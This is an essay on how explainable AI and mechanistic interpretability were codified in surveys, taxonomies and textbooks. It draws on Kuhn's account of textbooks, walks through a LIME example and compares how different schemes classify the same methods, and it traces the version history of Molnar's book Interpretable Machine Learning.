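# Textbooks, surveys and university courses that codified interpretability

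## What codifying a field means, and the two waves of interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to explain what machine-learning models do and why. Developers choose a training procedure and supply data, and the procedure sets the numbers inside the model, often billions of them. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes down the rule by which the finished model turns an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms their systems learn, and in almost all cases they don't.

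Researchers have written up interpretability for learners twice. From about 2016 they presented it as explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable to people. From about 2020 they presented it as mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Both times they turned scattered research into shared definitions, an ordered set of methods and teaching material, a process sociologists call codification. Students have little reason to doubt a method they meet in a textbook, so it matters whether the field was stable when it was codified.

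### Two waves and two kinds of question

Sharkey and colleagues sort interpretability research by the question researchers are trying to answer. In most of explainable AI, researchers ask "Why did my model make this particular decision?", while in mechanistic interpretability they ask "How did my model solve this general class of problems?"

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. In an invented example, a bank's model estimates that the average applicant has a 10% chance of failing to repay a loan. It estimates 30% for one woman, and the bank refuses her loan. Her scores might be +14 percentage points for missed payments, +9 for existing debts and −3 for a steady income, which add up to the 20-point difference between her estimate and the average. SHAP, a method from 2017 based on the Shapley value from game theory, produces scores that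 add up in this way.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish local explanations, which account for a single prediction, from global explanations, which cover the model and its logic as a whole. The bank's list of scores is also a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. The bank could instead have based its lending on a short decision tree that any loan officer can follow. Some attribution methods are model-agnostic, which means that they need only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, an analyst can change the debt figure, run the model again and note how far the estimate moves, whatever kind of model it is. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The applicant cannot judge it from the list,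 because the scores may look sensible while the estimate depends mostly on her postcode.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Brandt" once, "Ada" comes up again a page later, and the model gives "Brandt" a high probability. An attribution method might show that the earlier "Brandt" mattered, but a mechanistic researcher wants to know which parts of the network copied it. In many models these include attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. A head in an early layer adds to each position a trace of the word just before it, so the position of "Brandt" now carries a trace of "Ada". At the repeated "Ada", a head in a later layer matches the word to that trace and copies "Brandt" forward as the prediction. Researchers call the later head an induction head. The two heads form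 a small circuit, a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list induction heads among the early findings on language models, along with a circuit for indirect object identification. This circuit handles sentences such as "After Tom and Lucy sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the model has to supply the name that has occurred only once.

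The explanation involving two heads could be wrong, so researchers test it with a causal intervention. They change an internal activation (the numbers that a part of the network produces for a given text) and observe the output. For example, they might replace the later head's output with its output on a text without any repeated name. If the probability of "Brandt" drops, the head matters. If it doesn't change, either the explanation is wrong or another part of the network compensates.

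Unlike attention heads, much of what a network represents doesn't come in ready-made separate parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe single neurons as "polysemantic" because one neuron seems to respond to several kinds of thing. One attempt to get round this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features, in the hope that a person can read each one. The training penalises both errors in rebuilding the original activation and having many features active at once. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

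The two waves overlap. SHAP and some of the founding work on mechanistic interpretability date from the same year, and researchers do not always use the word "mechanistic" in the same sense. Sparse autoencoders also build on decades of earlier work on sparse coding. The word "wave" fits the successive bursts of teaching material better than it fits the underlying research.

### Codification in the sociology and history of science

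The sociologists of science Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton gave codification a narrower meaning in 1972, defining it as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations" (quoted in Oromaner 1981, *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession*). On their account, physics is highly codified and the social sciences are much less so. A young physicist can learn a compact theory and soon make a significant contribution, while a young sociologist first has to master a mass of facts and low-level theories. It is also hard to say what counts as a true contribution in a less codified field, so a scholar's personal standing has more influence on how colleagues receive the work.

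The definition has lasted better than the predictions. The sociologist Stephen Cole tested the predictions in 1979 and, as Oromaner reports, found little support for them. Young psychologists were about as likely to make important discoveries as young physicists and chemists, and physicists and sociologists did not differ significantly in the age at which they made their first significant contribution. We therefore have to judge how codified a field is by its content, not by the age of the people who succeed in it.

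Zuckerman and Merton defined codification in 1972 as the compression of findings into theory, and by that definition interpretability has not got very far. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of solid theoretical foundations for splitting a network into parts among the field's open problems. Surveys and courses have codified a more modest set of things, namely vocabulary, methods and exercises. These are enough to teach from, though the field may not have settled on them as knowledge.

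The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how teaching material relates to the state of a field in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He used "normal science" for research that builds on past achievements which a community accepts, for a time, as its foundation, and he called such an achievement a "paradigm". He wrote that textbooks, together with the popular and philosophical works modelled on them, "record the stable outcome of past revolutions". On this view, scientists write textbooks after one approach has won a disagreement about fundamentals, and they have to rewrite them when the field's language, problems or standards change.

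Kuhn's example of an unsettled field is optics before Newton. Some schools thought light was particles coming off bodies. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, or an interaction of the medium with something the eye gives off. Writers could not take any common body of belief for granted, so each started the subject from scratch. They chose supporting experiments fairly freely, because there was no standard set of methods or phenomena that everyone had to deal with. In their books, they responded to rival schools as much as to nature. Someone could have written a good survey of optics in 1650, but there was no consensus to record in it.

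A text may also create agreement before anyone has settled the results. If every newcomer learns the same definitions and works through the same exercises, a community will look united whether or not its methods work. Some of Kuhn's own history suggests this. He writes that before textbooks became popular early in the nineteenth century, classics such as Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* defined a field's legitimate problems and methods for later generations. They did this partly by leaving so many problems open.

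In his account of John Dalton's atomic theory, most chemists accepted the theory while much of the evidence was still negative. The theory required a ratio of 2 to 1 between the oxygen weights in the two oxides of copper, but Joseph Proust, a fine experimentalist whose views were close to Dalton's, had measured 1.47 to 1. Chemists took almost another generation to bring the measurements into line. The case is an imperfect model for a survey or a syllabus, because Dalton's theory made sharp numerical predictions that chemists could go on to check. Historians since Kuhn have also found less sudden rupture in science than he described.

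If surveys and courses record agreement that researchers have already reached, shared terms should appear in research papers before they appear in surveys, and the methods students learn should mostly hold up. If surveys and courses create that agreement, the terms should spread from a few texts, and experiments should still be overturning methods that students have already learned. Both accounts may well be partly true.

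### Three tests of stability

We can judge whether a field was stable by whether people agreed on its terms, whether content carried over from one edition or list to the next, and whether the methods it taught held up in later experiments.

A field agrees on its terms when different groups define the main words compatibly and put the same method in the same class. It lacks agreement when every author has to define the words afresh, or when two authors unknowingly use one word for different things. Chemists had the second problem around 1800. Proust held that all chemical reactions occur in fixed proportions, and Claude Berthollet held that they do not. Neither could convince the other, because what Berthollet counted as a compound of varying proportions was for Proust only a physical mixture.

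Matching definitions are weak evidence on their own. Kuhn notes that chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with a definition of "element" quite close to the modern one, but Boyle offered it only to argue that no such thing exists. Citation counts are even weaker evidence. Oromaner describes a study of theoretical high-energy physics papers by Moravcsik and Murugesan, who judged about two-fifths of the references to be perfunctory, meaning that they only acknowledged other work in the same area. A survey with thousands of citations may therefore have far fewer readers who use its definitions. A canon is better evidence. It consists of the works and methods that most surveys, books and syllabi of a period have in common, provided that their authors also mean the same things by the same words.

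To test whether a field's content survives, one can compare an old edition with a new one, or an old list of open problems with its successor. The field does well if most of the methods reappear and the new material fits the old chapter structure. It does badly if authors drop chapters, rebuild the structure, or abandon old questions without answering them. A question that disappears because someone answered it counts in the field's favour. The comparison can mislead, since an author may keep a chapter mainly because teachers expect it, and one author's revisions reflect only that author's judgement.

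Later experiments are the hardest test of a textbook's methods. Researchers can apply a method where they already know the right answer, such as to a model in which they have planted a simple rule. They can also alter a model and see whether the explanation changes with it. A method passes if it recovers the planted rule, within whatever limits the textbook gave. It would count as a failure if attribution scores barely changed after researchers scrambled the model's weights, or if removing a circuit left intact the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Many methods will work only on small models or under narrow conditions, and the judgment of the textbook then depends largely on whether it stated those limits.

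A field can do well on terms and content and still lose its methods later, so it also matters how long those methods last. Eighteenth-century physicists largely agreed, following Newton's *Opticks*, that light consists of material corpuscles. The wave theory replaced that doctrine in the early nineteenth century, and photons replaced the wave theory in the early twentieth. If a doctrine lasts a hundred years, it was stable in a useful sense when it was written down, which can hardly be said of a method that fails two years after the first course on it.

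### When each wave began

Any statement about how fast researchers codified a wave needs a date to count from, and for each wave at least two are defensible.

The early date for explainable AI is 2004, when van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI, according to Schwalbe and Finzel, who cite an earlier survey by Carvalho and colleagues. Schwalbe and Finzel trace the idea back to John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for AI systems that reason in a formal language people can follow. The later date is about 2015, when work on explanation methods, especially model-agnostic ones, grew rapidly. Two of the standard methods soon followed, LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. The name XAI became popular only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it.

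Mechanistic interpretability can be dated from 2017, when Chris Olah and colleagues published work on feature visualisation in the online journal *Distill*, or from 2020, when their Circuits articles described networks as features connected by understandable algorithms. Feature visualisation produces images that strongly activate a chosen part of an image-recognition network, which helps researchers guess what that part detects. Barez and colleagues treat both efforts as the foundation of the modern field. They also say that its scope is still evolving and that much older work can count as part of its history, back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 papers on how networks represent concepts.

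The choice of starting date matters far more for explainable AI than for mechanistic interpretability. A 2018 survey of explainable AI comes fourteen years after 2004 but only three after 2015, whereas a 2024 text on mechanistic interpretability comes seven years after 2017 and four after 2020. The 2004 date marks the appearance of a name, while the others mark bodies of research. Counting from 2004 makes explainable AI look slow to reach its textbooks, largely because the label existed for years before it caught on, so 2015 and 2020 are probably the fairest pair for comparing the waves. But 2015 is an approximate date for a gradual rise, and the three-year interval could as easily be two or four.

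## Definitions, taxonomies and surveys of explainable AI

### Rule extraction before 2015

Rule extraction, a branch of explanation research, had a survey with its own taxonomy twenty years before the wider field took off around 2015. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified methods that turn a trained neural network into statements such as "if the applicant has missed two payments and has no savings, refuse the loan". *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first such method to 1988 and reports many papers from the 1990s, then a decline, and a revival in recent years.

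The 1995 taxonomy has five dimensions: the form of the rules, how far a method looks inside the network ("translucency"), whether the method requires a special network or training procedure ("portability"), the quality of the rules, and the computing cost. Later surveys of rule extraction mostly kept translucency, which divides methods into three types. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its inputs and outputs. A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then merges them into rules linking inputs to outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but extracts rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

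Several of these ideas later reappeared under other names. El Mekkaoui and colleagues match translucency to the modern division between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. The old criteria for good rules also included fidelity, the share of cases where the rules agree with the network, which was an early measure of faithfulness. Accuracy was a separate criterion, the share of cases where the rules are correct. If a network gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and the rules reproduce all its answers, their fidelity is 100% and their accuracy is 90%. Other terms, such as portability, are harder to translate. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare portability in one passage to the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation, and in another to the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

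Computing time is one reason why rule extraction did not enter the later canon. A typical decompositional method looks for every combination of inputs that switches a unit on. With n binary inputs there can be 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. Deep networks have many layers of such units. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, found only limited work on extracting rules from deep networks. According to *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the runtime of two later extractors, DeepRED and REM-D, still grows exponentially.

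But pedagogical methods avoid that search, so the computation it requires can't be the whole explanation. TREPAN, a program from the 1990s, queries a network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Its designers, Craven and Shavlik, claimed in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* that it scaled well to large networks and maintained high fidelity. Yet in *Rule Extraction* (1999), they complained that nearly a decade of active research had made less impact than it should have. El Mekkaoui and colleagues tentatively suggest that interest in neural networks had faded.

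Demand probably also shifted from explanations of whole networks to explanations of single decisions. Of the 81 distinct methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 explain the whole network and 3 explain a single decision. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, consider explanations of single decisions the prevalent kind in current research. A customer who is refused a loan wants to know about her own case, and a rule set for the whole network may run to hundreds of lines.

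*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, published in 1995, had 966 citations by 2024, according to its publisher's page. But the next generation of definitions did not start from it.

### Position papers that fixed the vocabulary

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites none of the rule-extraction surveys. He observes that machine-learning researchers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasons that either everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concludes that the second is true.

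Part of Lipton's evidence was that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons: trust, knowledge of causes, models that carry over to new situations, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. Lipton describes a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk, so the model was unfit for that use despite being accurate on past records. Lipton thought most demands for interpretability arose in cases like this, when the measure that developers optimise leaves out something people care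 about.

He then divided the proposed remedies into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else the model can tell us. Transparency can mean any of the following:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
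- **Algorithmic transparency:** we understand the training procedure, for instance because we can prove that it always arrives at the same unique solution.

Lipton used these distinctions to dispute the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If it has five familiar inputs, it's transparent in every sense. If it has ten thousand, nobody can simulate it, and if engineers have also combined the raw data into obscure variables, nobody can decompose it either, which leaves only algorithmic transparency. A small neural network could be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Even weights that look meaningful can be fragile, since the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

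Lipton lists four common kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisations, local explanations, and examples of similar cases. Developers can add these without losing accuracy, but the explanations can mislead. If someone trains a second model to imitate the explanations people give, its text may sound plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decision. Lipton compares this with admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" to explain choices that reflect racial or gender bias. He points out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that we can only interpret them after the fact.

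Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also found "little consensus" on what interpretability is. They adapted a dictionary definition, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", rather than splitting the word into separate meanings, and then turned to how to measure interpretability. They thought researchers had mostly relied on a sense that they would know it when they saw it.

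Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that not every system needs explanations. A machine that sorts letters by postcode doesn't, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the results. Explanations become useful when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A bank, for example, may want a fair lending model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position.

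Their three levels of evaluation differ in how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For instance, researchers might measure whether an explanation helps doctors make better diagnoses, and compare the result with how well human-written explanations help. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human subjects. Researchers use a formal stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs an explanation mentions.

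The last kind is the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that a shallow tree, for example, is good evidence of interpretability only if experiments with human subjects have already shown that people understand shallow trees better. They also proposed filling a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, with scores for how well each method helped on each task. Statistical techniques like those used to recommend films could then find the hidden factors that make tasks alike. They admitted that this would be expensive, since each cell needs its own experiment.

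Later authors quickly adopted both vocabularies. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) repeats Lipton's division and his three kinds of transparency. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) sets out the three levels of evaluation. Schwalbe and Finzel built the evaluation part of their taxonomy on these levels, which also appear in *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision-making.

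The definitions changed somewhat as later papers restated them. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) attributes to Lipton the view that post-hoc explanations uncover the importance of a model's parameters, but he had explicitly placed that aim under transparency. Schwalbe and Finzel describe human-grounded measures as those that require subjective judgment. That fits choosing between two explanations, but not predicting a model's output, because that task has a right answer.

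### Miller's findings from the social sciences

Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim were computer scientists arguing about what their field's terms meant. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller surveyed more than 250 publications to find out what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already knew about how people explain things to each other. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

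Tim Miller's "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences" (2019) reports four main findings about how people explain things to each other. People ask contrastive questions, such as why a bank refused an applicant a loan when it accepted her brother. They expect one or two causes rather than the complete list, and cognitive biases influence which causes are selected. Probabilities explain less well than causes, so telling the applicant that "most people with your profile default" is unsatisfying unless she also learns what about the profile leads to default. Explanation is also social, so a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

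The contrastive finding also makes the task easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, points out that the explainer only has to account for the difference between two cases, without knowing every cause of either. If the applicant and her brother differ only in their missed payments, the bank can leave out everything they share.

Miller's findings concern the explanations people ask for and accept, not whether those explanations are faithful to the model. A short, well-chosen cause may satisfy the person who asked and still be wrong. Lipton had warned about this when he described explanations that developers optimise to placate people. Together, the two papers imply that researchers must test an explanation both against the model and with its users.

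The contrastive form soon became a research area. Schwalbe and Finzel describe seven surveys on contrastive and counterfactual explanations, all published from 2019 to 2021. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, for instance that the bank would have lent to the applicant if her debts had been £3,000 lower. In one of these surveys, Verma and colleagues say the altered case should be realistic, stay close to the original, change few features, and require only changes the person can make, such as paying off a debt rather than becoming younger. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods in 2021 and found that user studies were often missing, so Miller's complaint about intuition still applied after researchers had adopted his terms.

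### How surveys turn papers into a scheme

El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe in detail how they built their classification scheme. They searched academic databases and earlier surveys for methods of extracting rules from one type of network, with no limit on publication year. They screened titles, abstracts and keywords, then kept the 89 papers that had a clear method and experiments. For each paper they filled in a form with the year, the venue and the method's place on the 1995 dimensions, and they revised the form as they read. They decided that the old categories did not clearly show which techniques the methods use, so they added a dimension for technique, with classes such as search, surrogate models and attribution.

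New schemes multiply partly because researchers who write a survey have to show what it adds to earlier ones, and a new dimension is an obvious thing to add. The new dimension may well be useful, as it was here, but the next team can always find another dimension to add.

The large general surveys of explainable AI appeared between 2018 and 2020. Adadi and Berrada (2018) covered 381 papers on methods, quality measures, cognitive questions and human-machine systems. Gilpin and colleagues covered similar topics for researchers in less detail and included rule extraction. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, both surveys were very well received. Guidotti and colleagues (2018) focused mainly on model-agnostic methods for tabular data and offered a formal way to specify what kind of explanation a user needs.

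Murdoch and colleagues (2019) discussed fewer methods and proposed three requirements: the model should predict well, the explanation should describe the model faithfully, and the explanation should give its audience relevant information. The first two are easy to confuse. An analyst who perfectly explains a bank's poor model of default learns what the model does, but hardly anything about which borrowers default. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) collected a very large number of methods and treated explainability, fairness and accountability as parts of "responsible AI".

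The surveys differ partly because they were written for different readers. A newcomer who wants to know what research exists needs the first kind of survey, while a company choosing a tool needs one closer to Guidotti and colleagues'. Schemes that sort the same methods for different purposes don't necessarily contradict each other. To find out whether they do, we have to compare how several of them classify the same method.

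### LIME step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) suits this purpose, because it's one of the best-known methods and it's simple enough to work through by hand. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin designed it to imitate a complex model near one case only. El Mekkaoui and colleagues set out the general procedure for such a local surrogate:

1. Take the case to be explained and the model's prediction for it.
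2. Generate many similar cases by changing its inputs.
3. Run the complex model on each of them and record its predictions.
4. Train a simple model to reproduce those predictions.
5. Read the explanation off the simple model.

In LIME the simple model is a sparse linear one, which means that it uses only a few inputs. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant with three missed payments and £20,000 of debt a 30% risk of default. The analyst tries some variants. With two missed payments the estimate falls to 25%, and with four it rises to 35%. With the original three missed payments and £18,000 of debt it is 28%, and with £22,000 it is 32%. A linear model fits all five cases:

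risk in % = 30 + 5 × (missed payments − 3) + 1 × (debt in thousands of pounds − 20)

For applicants similar to this one, each missed payment adds 5 percentage points and each £1,000 of debt adds 1. If the analyst had also varied the applicant's age and found that it hardly mattered, the sparse model would have left it out.

Real fits use far more variants and never match them perfectly. The analyst looks for the simple model g that minimizes the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants z, where f is the complex model. The weight w(z) is larger for variants closer to the original case, so errors there count more. The analyst makes variants of a text by deleting words and variants of an image by hiding patches.

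The formula holds only for cases close to the one being explained. For someone with ten missed payments and the same debt, it gives 65%, whereas the bank's model may level off at 50%. The explanation also depends on which variants the analyst chooses to generate and how fast the analyst makes the weights fall off, so two careful analysts can produce different explanations of the same decision.

Two decades earlier, TREPAN had already trained a simple model on a complex model's outputs, though to approximate the whole network at once.

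### The same method in three schemes

Lipton, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, and Atzmueller and colleagues all classify LIME, and they put it in differently named classes.

| Scheme | Class that contains LIME | Other methods in that class |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post-hoc, local explanations | Saliency maps |
| El Mekkaoui and colleagues | Attribution, perturbation methods | SHAP, Prediction Difference Analysis |
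| Atzmueller and colleagues | Model-agnostic methods | SHAP, RISE |

All three accounts give the same basic facts about LIME. It explains single predictions of a model after training, and it works by changing inputs or imitating outputs without looking inside the model. A reader who needs this kind of method would find LIME in any of them.

Researchers disagree about which methods to group with saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the network's output if they changed. Researchers usually compute it from gradients, which requires access to the network's internals. Lipton groups saliency maps with LIME because both explain a single prediction. Atzmueller and colleagues separate methods that need a network's internals from those that don't, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues put methods that pass a signal backwards through the network in a separate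 class.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues also have a class for local surrogates, and the steps they give for it describe LIME almost exactly. They nevertheless classify LIME as attribution, because it produces weights, while the methods they list as local surrogates produce rules or short programs. One of these is LORE, which generates variants of a case and fits a decision tree to the model's predictions. Atzmueller and colleagues treat rule-based methods of this sort as LIME with its linear model replaced, which makes LIME and LORE close relatives, whereas in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' scheme a change to the fourth step moves a method into a different class.

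The label given to a method can affect how people judge it. Someone who learns LIME as a surrogate will ask how closely the simple model matches the complex one near the input being explained, while someone who learns it as attribution is more likely to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other.

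### Surveys of surveys

By 2021 there were so many surveys of explainable AI that researchers had begun to survey them. Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar in two rounds for work published from 2010 to 2021. In the first round they looked for taxonomies, combining words such as "explain", "XAI" and "deep learning" with "taxonomy", "framework", "toolbox" and "guide". In the second they looked for general surveys. They scanned the titles of the first 300 results of each search and read the abstracts of the promising ones. They found more papers by following references and from the suggestions of their paper's reviewers.

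They reviewed over 70 surveys this way, most of them from 2019 to 2021, and described more than 50. They left out some that were very short or compared only a few methods. For each of the rest, they recorded the focus, length, intended readers and citations per year. Their list also includes software toolboxes and Christoph Molnar's online textbook.

Schwalbe and Finzel had to merge different terms for the same thing to build a single taxonomy. For example, training a simple model to imitate a complex one, as TREPAN and LIME do, had been called model induction, model distillation, the student-teacher approach and reprojection, and the resulting simple model had been called a proxy or a surrogate. They then arranged the taxonomy in the order in which someone would build an explanation system, starting with the task and the model to be explained, then the properties of the explanation method,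 and finally the measures of its quality. They illustrated the taxonomy with more than 50 methods.

Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish explicability, explainability, transparency, interpretability and comprehensibility, words that other authors use more loosely. In their glossary, interpretability requires that people can explain a model's decision and understand the model's purpose, and comprehensibility also requires some interaction with the system. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition has no condition about purpose, and Lipton denies that the word has a single meaning. A bank that promised its regulator an "interpretable" model would therefore promise something different under each of these accounts.

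Vilone and Longo published a comparable study in 2020 that covered 53 surveys, close to Schwalbe and Finzel's total. Vilone and Longo went further back in time and accepted more general topics. Schwalbe and Finzel object that several of the surveys on Vilone and Longo's list are quite short, very specific or have no structured taxonomy. The two lists may overlap, so their totals can't be added. Also in 2020, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues reviewed 18 surveys that cover both explainable AI and visual analytics, none later than 2018.

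### Whether many taxonomies mean agreement

A large number of taxonomies is weak evidence for or against agreement among researchers. Researchers publish surveys when there are too many papers to read, and different readers need different surveys. Comparing the contents of the taxonomies gives better evidence.

The comparison suggests agreement on a few broad distinctions, and Schwalbe and Finzel found many points of overlap. Authors regularly separate readable models from post-hoc explanations, explanations of single decisions from those of whole models, and methods that need a model's internals from methods that don't. The last distinction already existed in 1995 as the contrast between decompositional and pedagogical methods. Atzmueller and colleagues still used all three distinctions in 2024.

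There is less agreement below that level. Schwalbe and Finzel examined five detailed discussions of the properties of explanation methods, including the one by Murdoch and colleagues, and found that each contained aspects missing from the other four. In a settled field, one would expect the later lists to contain most of the earlier ones. Explainable AI is still better off than optics before Newton, Kuhn's example of a field where each writer had to start from scratch, because its authors borrow headings from one another. But they often redefine what those headings cover.

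Lipton in 2016 and Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017 both reported that the field had no agreed meaning for "interpretability". Within two years, other authors were repeating their categories as a standard framework, though no experiment in between had settled anything that would explain the change. A few texts seem to have created the agreement on these categories that later surveys recorded. This does not apply to the broad distinction between looking inside a model and treating it as a black box, which people working on rule extraction had arrived at independently.

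Researchers still agreed least on how to judge an explanation. In 2024 Atzmueller and colleagues introduced a journal's special issue with a scheme of seven dimensions. Under evaluation they list fidelity, model size, predictive performance and user studies. The first three can be computed without human subjects, but Doshi-Velez and Kim would have accepted a measure like model size only after experiments had shown that people understand smaller models better. Atzmueller and colleagues also note that very simple explanations can be less convincing than more complex ones.

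## The online book Interpretable Machine Learning and the printed books around it

### How the book began

Schwalbe and Finzel's list of surveys includes a free online textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Christoph Molnar began it in 2017 as a side project, according to the *Books* page on his website. He was then working four days a week as a statistician in clinical research, and he used his day off to read about interpretability. He looked for an overview but found only research papers and a few blog posts. "No books, no tutorials, no overview papers, nothing", he wrote in the second edition's *Preface by the Author*. So he wrote the overview himself, partly to learn the subject.

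In the third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar writes that he found "no comprehensive guide", which seems right. Andrews and colleagues had surveyed rule extraction in 1995, and Lipton had reviewed the meanings of interpretability in June 2016. Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper and Miller's survey both date from 2017. But none of these would have taught a statistician how to compute an explanation for a model and read the result. Large general surveys of methods only began to appear in 2018. Molnar also co-wrote an overview paper with the same main title as the book (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020).

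Molnar started his book when LIME was a year old and SHAP had only just appeared, and he was new to the field. Kuhn, by contrast, describes scientists writing textbooks after they have settled their disagreements about fundamentals. In a Leanpub interview, *Christoph Molnar, Author of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), Molnar says he put the book online once he had a few chapters and announced it on Twitter. The number of readers surprised him and encouraged him to continue. A few months after he started writing, he also began a PhD on the subject.

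### Established methods only

In version 1.0 of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar (2019) tells readers that the book leaves out the newest methods because researchers were publishing too fast for anyone to keep up. He chose established methods and basic concepts instead, which would help readers judge new papers for themselves. He repeats this explanation almost word for word in the third edition's *Introduction*, six years later.

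Molnar doesn't define "established". Version 1.0 covered both linear regression, which statisticians were already using at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and LIME, which was three years old. The rule did delay coverage of some methods. Molnar covered Shapley values from early on, but he gave SHAP, a 2017 method based on them, its own chapter only in 2022.

The rule also makes the book look more stable than the research, because an author who waits to see which methods catch on will have fewer chapters to delete later. If most chapters remain from one edition to the next, that shows that a core of methods stayed in use, but very little about the turnover among the methods he left out.

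### What changed from version to version

Molnar publishes a changelog with the book's source files, so it's possible to date most of the chapters.

| Version | Date | Method chapters added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 August 2018 | Added decision rules, counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples, prototypes and criticisms, influential instances |
| 0.6 | 2 November 2018 | Added accumulated local effects plots, extensions of linear models |
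| 0.7 | 21 November 2018 | None |
| 1.0 | 21 February 2019 | None |
| 2.0 | 4 March 2022 | Added SHAP, anchors, functional decomposition, feature visualisation |
| Third edition | 13 March 2025 | Added ceteris paribus plots, leave-one-feature-out importance; removed "Other Interpretable Models" |

To compare the tables of contents, I call a chapter a method chapter if it explains at least one type of readable model or one explanation method. I don't count introductions, descriptions of data, or chapters about evaluation or the future.

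By this rule, version 1.0 has 19 method chapters and the third edition has 26. Molnar kept 18 of the 19, three of them under new or shortened names (e.g. "Feature Importance" became "Permutation Feature Importance"). He dropped only "Other Interpretable Models", a short chapter on two simple classifiers, because he thought it raised more questions than it answered. The third edition's sales page still lists that chapter (Molnar, 2025, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). The table shows six of the eight new chapters. The other two, on saliency maps and detecting concepts, are in the part on neural networks and predate the third edition.

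Nearly all the content survived, even though Molnar had added seven of the 19 chapters in the half-year or so before version 1.0, when he first called the book finished.

The arrangement of the chapters lasted less well. In version 1.0, Molnar divided the methods into readable models, model-agnostic methods and example-based explanations, which use cases from the data. In 2022 he regrouped them into local methods, global methods and methods for neural networks, and dropped the example-based group. Counterfactual explanations are now among the local methods, and prototypes (typical cases that represent the data) are among the global ones. Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and influential instances (training cases that strongly affect the model) had counted as model-agnostic but are now in the part on neural networks. Like LIME in the surveys, these methods changed class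 but otherwise stayed the same.

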